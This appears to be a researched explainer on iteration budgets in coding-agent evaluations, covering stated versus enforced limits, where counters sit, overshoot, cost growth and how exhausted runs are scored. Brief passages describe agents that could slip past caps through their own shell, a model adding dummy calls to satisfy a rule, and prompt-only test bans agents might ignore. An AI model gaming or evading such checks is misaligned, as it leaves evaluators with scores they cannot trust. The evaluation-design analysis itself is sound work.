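# Iteration budgets in coding-agent evaluations: limits stated in the prompt and caps enforced by the harness

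## What is an iteration budget, and when is it soft or hard?

An iteration budget is the number of turns, tool calls, test runs or submissions that a coding agent may use on a task. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read files, edit code and run commands, and choosing its next action after seeing the results. Researchers evaluate an agent by giving it programming tasks, often fixing real bugs in existing codebases, and running grading tests on the code it produces. The resolve rate is the share of tasks, or of runs, in which the agent's code passes every grading test.

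An agent's loop of editing and testing may never end on its own, so an evaluation's designers must decide whether to set a limit and what it should be. If they set one, they must also decide whether to state it in the prompt and whether the harness should stop the agent when it reaches the limit. The harness is the software that runs the loop, passes tool calls to the environment, applies limits and records the outcome. Benchmarks differ considerably in these choices.

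### One run, counted four ways

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, describes a short run that starts with a prompt to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness sends the model this prompt and descriptions of the available tools. In its first response, the model requests a shell command that runs the tests. The harness executes the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. In its second response, the model requests the source file and its tests, and the harness returns both. In its third, the model requests an edit to the source and then another test run, which passes. The fourth response reports the fix in plain text and contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

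A turn is one model response plus the execution of any tool calls it contains, so this run took four turns. A tool call is one request to run a tool. The run had five, since a turn can contain several. A test run is a tool call the agent uses to check its own work, and the agent made two. A submission is an answer handed in for grading, which in an evaluation would be the code as it stood when the agent stopped, so there was one. The effect of a budget therefore depends on its unit as much as its number. For this run, a budget of four turns would have been exactly enough, four tool calls would have cut off the second test run, and four test runs would have been twice what the agent needed.

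Test runs and submissions are easy to confuse because both can involve running the same tests. *Inspect*, an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates them with a submit tool. According to the *inspect_ai.agent* reference page, the loop continues until the model calls this tool, and the model gets one submission by default, though the evaluator can allow more if the first is wrong. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of agents fixing Python bugs, distinguishes them by timing. The agent may run the selected tests as it works, and the harness runs them once more for the score after the attempt ends.

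Anthropic notes that with a maximum of two turns, the auth.ts run would have stopped before the edit. With a maximum of three, the agent would have made the edit and passed the tests, leaving correct code on disk, but the harness would have returned an error code instead of the final message. Both cases are examples of budget exhaustion, in which a run ends because it reached the cap and not because the agent finished.

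The meaning of "turn" varies between sources, so limits stated in turns need careful reading. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines a turn as a single model generation, which gives the same count as above. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses the word for everything OpenAI's coding agent does between a user's request and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, another page of the company's documentation, also uses the longer sense, so usage varies even within one company.

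### Disclosure and enforcement

A soft limit is a budget stated in the prompt but not enforced by the harness. A hard cap is a budget that the harness enforces, whether or not the agent is told about it. These terms combine two separate choices, disclosure and enforcement. Disclosure means telling the agent its budget, either once at the start or repeatedly as a count of what remains. Enforcement means having the harness end the run, or block the next call, at the limit. An evaluator can make each choice independently, which gives four cases. The last column of the table applies them to a budget of five test runs.

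| Case | Prompt states the budget | Harness enforces it | What happens when the agent requests a sixth test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | No | The tests run |
| Stated only (soft limit) | Yes | No | The tests run, and the agent is one over budget |
| Enforced silently (hard cap) | No | Yes | The harness blocks the call or ends the run, with no earlier warning |
| Stated and enforced (hard cap) | Yes | Yes | The harness blocks the call or ends the run, as the prompt said it would |

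Suppose an agent with no limit has to fix a date parser that crashes on 29 February. It makes small edits, running the tests after each one, and reaches a correct fix on its seventh test run. It submits the fix, and the evaluator records the task as resolved in seven test runs.

If a sentence is added to the prompt saying that the agent may run the tests at most five times, and nothing else changes, the agent might make larger edits between test runs and finish within five. It might also carry on as before and finish on the seventh. Scoring is then awkward, because the evaluator can either count the task as resolved, which makes the budget only advice, or count it as a failure, which enforces the budget when the agent can no longer react.

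With a silent cap of five test runs, which the prompt doesn't mention, the agent has no reason to behave differently from the unlimited agent, so it uses its first five runs on small edits. If the harness ends the session at the sixth request, the file is graded with any half-finished edit still in it and probably fails. If the harness only blocks the call and returns an error message, the agent learns about the cap and can still submit something.

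When the prompt states the cap and the harness enforces it, the limit is the same, but the agent can plan around it. It could read more of the parser before the first test run, or save the fifth run for a final check. It could also use too few runs and submit a fix it never tested. Experiments are needed to show which of these real agents do.

Few experiments test all four cases. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, did so for token budgets on small program-repair tasks, calling the conditions baseline, info-only, silent-bare and announced. Because adding any sentence to a prompt can change what a model does, they added a fifth condition with an enforced cap and an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the prompt. A more common design changes both the prompt and the cap at once. Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, compared an unlimited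 agent with one that had a hard turn limit and was reminded at every step how many turns remained. A difference between those two agents could come from the cap, the reminder, or both.

The stated budget and the enforced budget can differ in size and in how much of a run they cover. In Anthropic's interface, a developer can give Claude a token budget for a whole task. Claude receives this budget as a running countdown, and the documentation calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate parameter sets a hard cap on the tokens generated in each request.

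### Limits on tokens, money and time

An iteration budget limits the number of events. Harnesses can also limit quantities. UK AISI lists tokens, cost, clock time, and "working" time, which excludes periods such as waiting for an overloaded model provider. Each of these limits can work as an iteration budget because every turn uses some of the quantity, though none is an iteration budget by definition.

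Some evaluations deliberately set a token cap to match a number of attempts. Nabi and colleagues set theirs at roughly the number of tokens used in one, two and four repair attempts, so their "medium" cap of 1,532 tokens on the larger task set allows about two. Other limits restrict iterations as a side effect. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* allows eight model responses per attempt, but also ends the attempt if the next request would exceed an estimated 96,000 bytes of input. Since the agent always receives the full test output, a few long error logs could end an attempt before the eighth response. Time limits can also reduce the number of iterations. The sample configuration in UK AISI's manual gives a task 15 minutes and each shell command at most 3, so five commands that hang would use up the task's time.

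When a run has several limits, the one it reaches first is its effective budget. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit competing programs over several rounds, allows 30 turns and one dollar of model usage per round. Runs almost never reach the dollar limit, but some models often use all their turns, so the turn limit is effectively their budget.

The number of turns that fit in a token or time budget depends on the agent, though. A model that writes long explanations gets fewer turns out of 100,000 tokens than a terse one, and a slow model gets fewer out of an hour than a fast one. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its remaining turns exactly but can't reliably estimate its token use. Findings about telling agents their token budgets may therefore not carry over to turns.

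### Why each turn costs more than the last

A language model keeps no memory between requests. On every turn the harness usually sends the whole history again: the task, every earlier response and every tool output. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) works out the simplest case. If each turn adds *t* tokens, the request at turn *k* contains *kt* tokens, and a run of *n* turns sends a total of

$$t + 2t + \dots + nt = t\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

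With 1,000 new tokens per turn, a 20-turn run sends 210,000 input tokens and a 40-turn run sends 820,000, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input.

Caching reduces this growth considerably. Providers store the part of a request that repeats the previous one and charge about a tenth of the normal input price for it, according to *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026). At that discount, the 20-turn run costs as much as 39,000 full-price input tokens (20,000 new ones, plus a tenth of the other 190,000) and the 40-turn run as much as 118,000, so doubling the length triples the input bill. Bolin writes that caching makes the computation needed to run the model linear in the length of the conversation. The bill grows faster than that because providers still charge for cached tokens.

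How much the discount matters is clear from the published numbers. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, reconstructed the costs of 600 published coding-agent runs, with median lengths between 60 and 134 turns depending on the model and harness. Under near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and charging full price for all of them overstated the cost about sevenfold. Some well-known cost figures have this problem. Gao and Peng report $585.21 for running Claude 4 Sonnet without a turn limit on 100 tasks, and that is exactly what their 186 million input and 1.8 million output tokens come to at list price, with no cache discount. Applying Kumar's cache share and a 90% discount gives something like $90. (This is rough, since the share comes from other models.)

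Even after the discount, differences in cost between runs mostly reflect the number of turns. In Kumar's sample, the number of turns accounts for 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, compared with 4% for the average size of tool outputs. Part of this is expected, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. The analysis also doesn't establish that agents could use fewer turns and still solve the same tasks.

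### Why evaluators set limits

Evaluations set iteration budgets partly to control cost, which is hard to predict without a limit. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* found that the same task in the same configuration took from 7 to 18 turns.

Limits also stop runs that are making no progress. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of repair loops, describes systems that oscillate, with each repair introducing a new fault. In one unlimited run that Gao and Peng examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread an error message, spent dozens of turns rewriting the same method and undoing its own changes, and produced a wrong patch after 82 turns. A cap limits the waste in such cases, but it can also stop a run that was about to succeed.

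The remaining reason is comparability, since a model that gets 200 turns has an advantage over one that gets 20. Giving every model the same limit removes that advantage, but the number chosen often has little basis. *Is Three the Magic Number?* notes that existing work tends to pick a small fixed number of repair attempts without empirical justification.

An iteration cap of any size affects what the score measures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, and a cap is part of the harness. The model that fixes the date parser on its seventh test run resolves the task with no limit but probably fails it under a silent cap of five. Inspect still scores runs that hit a limit, and UK AISI says they nearly always count as incorrect. Unless the evaluator also reports why each run ended, readers can't tell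 from the resolve rate which tasks the agent was unable to solve and which it ran out of budget to finish.

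## What limits do coding benchmarks set, and what do they tell the agent?

Coding benchmarks set very different limits, even when they share a harness. Four recent evaluations that use mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a shell, allow the agent 30, 120, 250 and 1,000 turns. In this harness the model sends one command per turn, so the number of turns, steps and commands is the same.

The 30-turn limit in *CodeClash* applies to one round. Its tournaments last 15 rounds, so a model gets up to 450 turns, although it keeps no memory between rounds and may spend some of each round's turns rereading its own notes. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 120 commands for each new file the agent had to add to a Python library. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026)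 allowed 250 steps per task in its runs of 36 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) allowed 1,000 steps for a much larger job, in which the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way.

Agents may rarely reach a large limit. In ProgramBench, GPT 5.4's median run took 10 steps, and 90% of its runs finished within 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most steps, with a median of 443 and a 95th percentile of only 840. CodeClash has a tighter limit of 30 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23 turns, and GPT-5 and o3 took about 15.

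Other benchmarks limit different quantities. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of rounds in which one agent writes requirements and a second agent implements them. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits clock time on tasks where the agent must find and fix a bug without being given a description of it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) limits submissions on short problems in languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, each a single character. In the table, "unstated" means that the researchers' description of their set-up does not specify the point.

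| Benchmark or study | Unit limited | Number | What the agent is told | What enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeClash* | Turns and model cost, per round | 30 and $1 | A running count in every observation | Harness | Editing ends and the code competes as it stands |
| Yang and colleagues, ProgramBench | Steps and clock time | 1,000 and 6 hours | A warning when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain | Harness | The run ends |
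| Zhou and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Steps and clock time | 250 and 2 hours | Unstated | Harness | At 2 hours, the run ends and counts as unresolved; at 250 steps, unstated |
| Ma and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent | Commands, model cost and clock time | 120, $5 and 2,400 seconds | Commands used so far; whether it also knows the cap is unstated | Harness | Hidden tests run on whatever file exists |
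| Ma and colleagues, OpenCode | Clock time | 2,400 seconds | Nothing in the task instructions | Harness | Hidden tests run on whatever file exists |
| Chen and colleagues, SWE-CI | Rounds of two agents | 20 | Nothing | The loop that runs the agents | The loop stops; the score covers every round |
| Chen and colleagues, SWE-CI | The agent's own test runs | 0 | Not to run tests | Unstated | Unstated |
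| Yao and colleagues, SWEeper-Bench | Clock time | 8 hours | Nothing | Unstated | Unstated |
| Sharma and colleagues | Submissions per problem | 3 | The limit, in the prompt | Harness | The problem closes |
| Sharma and colleagues | The agent's own test runs | Unlimited | That they are unlimited | – | – |

Benchmarks differ as much in when they tell the agent about its limit as in the limit itself. Agents in *CodeClash* can track their budget use from the first turn. ProgramBench warns the agent in the last 2% of the steps or the last 3% of the time, asking it to wrap up and make sure its solution compiles. This leaves time to repair a broken build but not to change the design. In SWEeper-Bench the limit never appears in the prompt, so an agent that reached it would have had no chance to prepare.

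### Limits in dollars and hours

An earlier convention was to limit spending. In 2024, SWE-agent, the predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, capped each task at $4 of model usage. When a run went over, SWE-agent automatically submitted any edits made so far.

A dollar cap lets some models complete far more of a run than others. Yang and colleagues set no cost limit, and GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33 per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09. A $4 cap would have stopped the average Sonnet run after about a seventh of its spending and would not have affected the average GPT 5.4 run. Providers also change their prices, so the amount of work a dollar cap allows changes from year to year.

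Time limits have a similar problem, because slower agents complete fewer turns in the same time. Three of these studies set both a time limit and a turn limit. Dividing the time limit by the turn limit gives about 29 seconds per turn for Zhou and colleagues, 22 for Yang and colleagues, and 20 for Ma and colleagues. An agent whose average turn takes longer than that, counting both the model's response and the command, runs out of time before it runs out of turns.

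How long a turn takes depends partly on hardware. Zhou and colleagues served each model on the smallest number of GPUs that worked reliably and ran up to 30 tasks at once, so how many steps a model could take in two hours probably depended on how it was served as well as on the model itself. They also left out some strong model families, including DeepSeek, because pilot runs took too long per task.

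Most agents finish well within the eight hours SWEeper-Bench allows. Average working time ranged from 12 minutes per task for Grok 4.6 to 102 minutes for Qwen 3.8 Flash. The agent decides when it has finished, but the prompt includes the instruction "Do not stop after the first issue you can patch". On three tasks, Qwen 3.8 Flash worked for nearly the full eight hours without producing a patch.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, sets each task's time limit in that task's configuration file, so a statement that two agents ran "under Terminal-Bench's limits" covers many different budgets.

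### One study, two budgets

Ma and colleagues built the RepoReuse benchmark to test whether agents call existing functions in a codebase or write them again. It has 75 chains of five requirements each, set in five Python libraries. For each requirement, the agent starts a fresh session in a copy of the library that includes everything it submitted earlier in the chain, and it must write one new file at a given path. They tested four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. OpenCode is an open-source product with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

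In mini-SWE-agent, the budget for one requirement was 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds. Each command could run for at most 120 seconds, and the harness stopped the agent after three malformed responses in a row. OpenCode has no built-in limit on steps or cost, so only the 2,400-second limit applied there. Ma and colleagues write in their main text that all configurations share the same budget, but the settings in their appendix show that the configurations share only the time limit.

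The researchers' only addition to the standard text that mini-SWE-agent shows the agent after each command was a count of the commands used so far. They report that without this count, agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. Agents had to explore because the requirement never names the library functions worth reusing, and a long search gives no sign that the budget is running out. The task instructions also warn that a missing file "scores zero however much you learned", but it isn't clear whether that warning was already in the prompt when agents were submitting nothing.

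This is a useful account from people who watched the runs, but it is weak evidence that counters help. Ma and colleagues don't report how many runs ended empty before or after they added the counter. They also don't say whether the agent knows that the cap is 120. If it doesn't, it can tell from a count of 90 that it has used a lot of commands, but not that it has 30 left.

The comparison between the two harnesses also can't isolate the effect of the budget. The agents in OpenCode had no command cap, dollar cap or added counter, but they also had different tools and a different sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's output is). The resolve rates also didn't change consistently across models. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash did better in OpenCode (72.3% against 66.4%), GPT-5.6 Terra did worse (44.5% against 48.8%), and GLM-5.3 scored 44.3% in both. The command cap evidently didn't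 keep agents from reading, since GPT-5.6 Terra viewed 1,150 lines of source per requirement under the cap and only 479 in OpenCode.

### What counts when the budget runs out

How harsh a limit is depends on what the evaluator does with unfinished work. Ma and colleagues run the hidden tests on whatever file the agent left at the required path, whether it finished, ran out of budget or crashed. If there is no file, every test fails. They don't retry such runs, and the next requirement in the chain starts from whatever the agent left behind, so running out of budget on one requirement can make later ones harder. An agent does well under this rule if it writes a rough version early and improves it. The same is true in *CodeClash*, where a player can lose a round just because its code is invalid at the end of the editing phase.

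Zhou and colleagues are stricter about time. They terminate a run at two hours and count it as unresolved, so even a correct fix already on disk gets no credit. Their rule for the 250-step limit is less clear. They say they extract and test the final patch after the agent terminates, but not whether they do this when the step limit stops the agent. If they do, the same unfinished patch could pass if the agent ran out of steps but would fail if it ran out of time.

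In SWE-CI, running out of rounds carries no penalty of its own. After each round, the researchers count how many tests the code passes and express the change as a share of the gap between the starting code and the target code. A value of 1 means that the agents have closed the gap, and a negative value means that they have broken tests that used to pass. If *a*₁ is this value after the first round, *a*₂ after the second and so on, the score over *N* rounds is the weighted average

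$$\text{score} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

where a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. A pair of agents that has closed 80% of the gap when the 20 rounds are over keeps credit for that progress. Under the usual all-or-nothing resolve rate, the same code would score zero.

The rule for submitting work matters even when two harnesses have identical limits. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models 17 programming tasks from finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures deform. They used two harnesses and limited each run to 200 iterations, two million tokens and two hours. SimpleAgent, which they wrote, can only run Python code and submit, and it rejects a submission unless the most recent execution finished without an error. OpenHands is a general-purpose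 harness with a browser, a terminal, planning tools and the ability to delegate work to other agents. In OpenHands, the agent submits by writing its answer to a file and then calling a "finish" action.

Of 510 runs in each harness, 9 in SimpleAgent and 83 in OpenHands ended at the token or time limit. Hamdi and colleagues count a run with no evaluated submission as a failure. On one task, Kimi K3 wrote correct code in all five trials with a single response and no tools, but in all five OpenHands trials it used up its tokens without submitting anything for evaluation and scored zero. The model could evidently solve the task, so the zero reflects how the budget and the harness worked together more than the model's ability to write the code.

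### Three submissions and an order to use them

The esoteric-language study combines an enforced limit, an explicit absence of limits and an unenforced order in a single prompt. Sharma and colleagues give the agent 80 problems in one language, in a fixed order and in one long session. The agent uses a script called harness.py to fetch the next problem, run a program on an input it chooses, submit a program for grading, check its progress or skip a problem. A problem counts as solved if a single submission passes all six hidden tests.

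The prompt allows the agent a maximum of three submissions per problem, and a constant in harness.py enforces this cap. Sharma and colleagues write that the agent can't bypass the cap, because it is in the script and not in the software that wraps the model. But the agent runs that script from its own shell, and the prompt forbids reverse-engineering it, so the protection may depend partly on the agent obeying that rule.

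The number of test runs is not capped, and the prompt states that the agent has "UNLIMITED test runs" and no time limit. Each run returns an error after ten million interpreter instructions. This limit stops infinite loops, which are easy to write in these languages, and none of the successful programs in the main results came near it.

The order is "Do NOT move to the next problem with unused submissions remaining." It sets a minimum, while the other two rules set maximums. It tells the agent to keep trying until it has solved the problem or failed three times, and to make each attempt genuinely different. The agent can't return to a problem, so it loses any submission it doesn't use.

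Suppose an agent's first submission passes four of the six tests. It can run its program on as many inputs as it likes, but it can't see the inputs that the program failed on. It revises the program, submits again and still passes only four. The prompt now requires a third attempt with a different approach. If that attempt fails, the harness closes the problem. If the agent calls the skip command instead, Sharma and colleagues describe nothing in the harness that would block the call. The note beside that command is looser than the main rule, since it permits skipping after an attempt. Two equally skilled models could therefore get different scores because one follows the prompt's instruction more faithfully.

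The prompt and the paper differ on two points that might affect how an agent spends its submissions. The prompt describes a separate verdict on each hidden test, while the paper describes only a total. With separate verdicts, an agent could tell that a revision had fixed one test and broken another, even if the total stayed at four. The prompt also describes a partial score as far better than none and lists total tests passed as part of the scoring. In the paper, a problem counts as zero even if the best submission passes five tests.

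In one variant of the study, Sharma and colleagues capped test runs at 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem. They write that the harness enforces this cap and the prompt doesn't, and that prompts stay the same unless they note a change. They note none here, so, taken literally, an agent with three test runs read in its prompt that it had an unlimited number. That would be worse for the agent than a cap the prompt didn't mention, because it would have a reason to use its first runs carelessly. The researchers may have edited that line of the prompt without mentioning it, and the scores from this variant are hard to interpret without knowing whether they did.

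### Limits that only the prompt states

None of these evaluations states a maximum number of turns or submissions and then relies on the agent to keep to it. The closest is SWE-CI's ban on running tests, which amounts to a budget of zero test runs. Its prompts tell both agents that they are "strictly PROHIBITED from actively executing pytest, unittest, or any other test commands".

The ban determines whether the cap of 20 rounds also limits how often the agents get test results. Between rounds, an external system runs the tests and puts the details of the failures in a folder for the first agent, the "architect". The architect reads them and writes up to five requirements, and the second agent, the "programmer", changes the code to meet them. If both agents obey the ban, they get new test results once per round, but a programmer that runs the tests itself can make and check many changes within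 one round. Chen and colleagues mention no cap on model responses within a round that would limit this indirectly.

The SWE-CI paper describes nothing that would block a test command and doesn't report how often agents tried one. The agents can read the test files, and the ban on running them would be unnecessary if the agents couldn't do so. It is therefore unclear whether the ban is a soft limit or a hard cap, and the same is true of the limit of five requirements per round.

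Other researchers have shown that such rules can be enforced. Hamdi and colleagues tried a version of SimpleAgent in which one agent writes code and another tests it. The coder may execute its code at most three times before handing a version to the tester, and the harness rejects a fourth request until the coder hands one over. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues forbade agents from writing a program that generates the answer. They stated the rule in the prompt, removed the shell and every other tool that could run such a program, and warned that a submission would fail if the workspace contained a generator script.

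An instruction to keep working is harder to enforce. In a separate experiment on 40 tasks, Yao and colleagues gave three models between 20 and 80 minutes and told them to continue until the deadline, which made the time limit a target. They don't describe what happened if an agent stopped early. A harness could prevent an agent from stopping, just as it could reject the skip command in the esoteric-language study, but it can't make the agent use the remaining time well.

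## How is a hard cap enforced, and what does it count?

A hard cap needs a counter and a rule for what happens when the count reaches the limit. What the counter can count depends on where it is placed in the evaluation, so two evaluations that each allow "50 calls" may allow very different amounts of work.

### Where the counter sits

| Position | What it can count | What it misses | What it can do at the limit |
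|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Turns and requested tool calls | What a command does once it starts | Refuse a call, ask for a last answer or end the run |
| Test or grading command | Every use of that command, even from inside a script | Model responses and all other commands | Refuse to run |
| Proxy between harness and model | Model requests, tokens and the tool calls written in each response | What a command does once it starts | Refuse the next model request |
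| Clock outside the run | Elapsed time | Everything else | Kill the run |

The agent loop is the simplest place for a counter, because every model response and tool request already passes through it. But if the agent runs a script that starts the test suite ten times, the loop counts only one shell command.

A counter inside the test command would record all ten. The three-submission cap in the esoteric-language study works this way, since the script that grades programs also counts submissions. But such a counter covers only its own command. An agent with a shell might run the underlying test program directly instead of using a counted `run_tests` command, unless the evaluator has blocked this.

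An evaluator who doesn't control the loop can enforce a cap with a proxy, a server that forwards requests from the harness to the model. In RSI-Bench's *Design an Agent Harness for Terminal Tasks*, an agent writes a harness around a fixed model, and the benchmark scores that harness on 20 hidden terminal tasks. The agent could delete a counter inside the loop, so the proxy enforces the limits instead. It allows 60 model calls and 400,000 tokens per task, and answers any further request with error 429, the standard web code for too many requests. A separate runner kills the harness and its processes after 240 seconds. These limits average about 6,700 tokens and 4 seconds per call, so a harness that sends long histories or waits for slow replies will probably run out of tokens or time before it makes 60 calls.

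A single turn can include several model requests. One harness written for this task sent three requests in parallel to have the model criticise its work, which used three calls at one point in the loop. A proxy also can't control what the harness does after the last permitted request. Another harness then deleted leftover build files before grading.

A timer outside the harness works without the harness's cooperation, but it doesn't distinguish a slow test suite from a slow model. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) reports that in 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls and 85% of tool-call time. A call counter counts each of those slow calls the same as a directory listing.

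### Once per turn or before every call

A harness that counts tool calls also has to decide when to compare the count with the cap. The simpler version checks once per turn, after running everything the model requested:

```
used = 0
repeat:
    response = ask_model(history)
    if response has no tool calls:
        stop (the agent has finished)
    for each call in response:
        run the call and add its result to history
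        used = used + 1
    if used >= cap:
        stop (the budget is exhausted)
```

The stricter version checks before every call:

```
used = 0
repeat:
    response = ask_model(history)
    if response has no tool calls:
        stop (the agent has finished)
    for each call in response:
        if used >= cap:
            add an error message to history
        else:
            used = used + 1
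            run the call and add its result to history
```

Suppose the cap is five calls, the agent has used four, and its next response contains four more. If the harness checks the cap only once per turn, all four run and the total is eight. If it checks before each call, it runs one and refuses the other three, so the total is five. When a response can contain up to *m* calls, a per-turn check can overshoot the cap by up to *m* − 1.

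This happened regularly in a study of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models, each at three precisions, on 115 competition programming problems. The agents had one tool, which ran Python code, and a cap of five calls that the prompt didn't mention. The harness checked the cap once per turn, and in roughly 10% of attempts the agent made more than five calls. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and precision, agents made a valid call in only about 44% of attempts. If the 10% is a share of all attempts, nearly a quarter of those with any tool use exceeded the cap.

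The extra calls probably help the agent less than ordinary ones. The model writes every call in a response before it gets the result of any of them, so an agent that overshoots this way gets more test results but no chance to revise its code between them.

The comparison operator in the check can also change the cap. Mehboob and colleagues write that the harness asks for a final answer when the agent reaches the budget, which corresponds to `>=` in the loops above, but their printed algorithm uses `>`. With `>`, an agent that makes one call per turn gets six calls instead of five. The `>` may be a misprint.

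In everyday use, the gap between turns and calls is usually small. The trace from Zhu and colleagues contains 357,161 steps (turns, as used here) and 432,510 tool calls, an average of 1.2 calls per step. The median is 1 and the 99th percentile is 4, so a call cap checked once per turn would rarely be exceeded by more than three calls. The average is 1.01 for Claude Code and 1.34 for Codex, so a cap of 50 turns would allow about 51 calls in the first and 67 in the second. Benchmark tasks may produce different ratios.

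A harness that checks the cap before every call may run only part of a response. If one call remains and the response contains an edit followed by a test run, the harness runs the edit but not the test. It also needs a turn limit, because otherwise the loop never ends if the model keeps requesting calls that the harness refuses. Some harnesses run several calls at once, as Anthropic's toolkit can with tools that only read files. These harnesses have to raise the count when a call starts, because if they waited until it finished, several calls could pass the check on the same old count.

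More frequent checks can't prevent every overshoot. Claude Code, for example, gets the cost of a response only when the response arrives, so the response that crosses a dollar cap always completes. Any subagents (agents that the main one started) can also spend a little more before they stop.

The overshoot can be larger when a lot of work happens between checks. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose controller delegates work to coding agents, with a budget of 1,200 model calls per ProgramBench task. The harness checks the budget only between rounds of delegation, so coding agents that are already running finish their assignments even if the budget runs out. Depending on the model, runs used about 89% to 101% of the budget. At 101%, the excess is about 12 calls, which is small next to 1,200 but would be serious under a cap of 20.

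### What one call can contain

Even an exact count of calls doesn't determine how much work an agent can do. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent can send a single command, such as moving an arm or taking a picture, or submit a Python program that combines many commands. A single command and a whole program each count as one call, whether or not they succeed.

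The pot-lifting task allows 42 calls. The researchers' solution, which relies on information about the scene that agents don't get, takes 42 commands. An agent that sends commands one at a time would have to finish in as few, while an agent that writes programs could in principle fit all 42 into one call. Lyu and colleagues therefore also limit simulated time, to 60 seconds for the pot. This time passes whenever the robot moves, whether a single command or a program moved it, and stops while the model is responding.

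The four most successful of their nine configurations submitted programs in 86% to 93% of their calls, compared with 16% to 35% for the other five. The call cap clearly restricted the two groups differently. But the programs may not be why the four did better, since stronger models are probably also better at writing programs.

Coding agents can do the same with an ordinary shell script. Suppose an agent is repairing a program whose tests are in ten files, and its whole transcript is as follows:

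| Turn | What the response contains | Tool calls | Test executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the directory, read the source file, read one test file | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Edit the source, run a script that loops over the ten test files | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Edit the source again, run the same script | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | Report that the tests pass | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 20 |

This run took 4 turns, 7 tool calls and 20 test executions. A cap of five turns wouldn't have affected it. A cap of five tool calls, checked before every call, would have blocked the second edit. A cap of five test executions, enforced inside the test command, would have stopped the first script with results for only five of the ten files. A proxy would have recorded four model requests.

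Caps on model calls also leave some work uncounted. One baseline that Dahal and colleagues tested on reasoning problems gives the model a Python workspace from which it can call a second model. Only model calls counted toward the budget, and the model often solved the problem in Python, which used none of it. The researchers tried rejecting any code that didn't call the second model, but the model added dummy calls. They then banned loops, arithmetic and imports in the workspace. A coding benchmark can't do that, because its tasks require running code, so it would have to limit execution time or count executions as well.

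How the harness treats failed calls can also matter. In Mehboob and colleagues' published algorithm, the harness treats any response without a valid tool call as the final answer, so a formatting mistake can end a run with most of the budget unused. This probably happened often to Devstral, one of the four models they tested, since about 77% of its tool calls at full precision didn't follow the required format.

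### What happens at the limit

When the budget runs out, the harness can score the run as a failure, grade the files as they stand, or allow one last answer. Suppose an agent would need 12 tool calls to finish its work on the date parser. By the fourth call it has found the faulty line, and the eighth call corrects it. The tenth call renames a function to make the code tidier, the eleventh updates the code that still uses the old name, and the twelfth submits. The result depends on both the cap and the rule:

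| Cap | State of the files | Score as failure | Grade current files | Allow one last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calls | Nothing edited | Fails | Fails | Passes if the agent can write the fix without testing it |
| 8 calls | Correct, but not submitted | Fails | Passes | Passes, unless the agent spoils the fix |
| 10 calls | Broken by the unfinished renaming | Fails | Fails | Passes if the last answer can still change files |

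The form of the last answer matters in the bottom row. In the quantization study, an agent that used up its calls was asked for its final solution as a block of code. This works for competition problems, where the answer is a single program. On a task set in an existing codebase, the answer is the state of the files, so the evaluator has to allow at least one more edit because a final text-only response can't change them.

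Some published scores depend on these rules. Lyu and colleagues grade the final state of the scene even if the agent ran out of budget. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 37 of 75 attempts in their own harness and 34 of 75 in Claude Code. Budget limits ended one of the 37 successful attempts and three of the 34. If running out had counted as failure, the success rates would have been 48.0% and 41.3% instead of 49.3% and 45.3%, widening the gap between the harnesses from 4.0 to 6.7 percentage points. A difference of a few attempts could change the ranking of closely matched agents.

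A harness that submits on the agent's behalf also has to choose what to submit. On their reasoning problems, Dahal and colleagues tell the agent that if it doesn't finish in time, the harness will submit the most recent worker's output. A run could therefore fail even if an earlier worker had found a correct answer.

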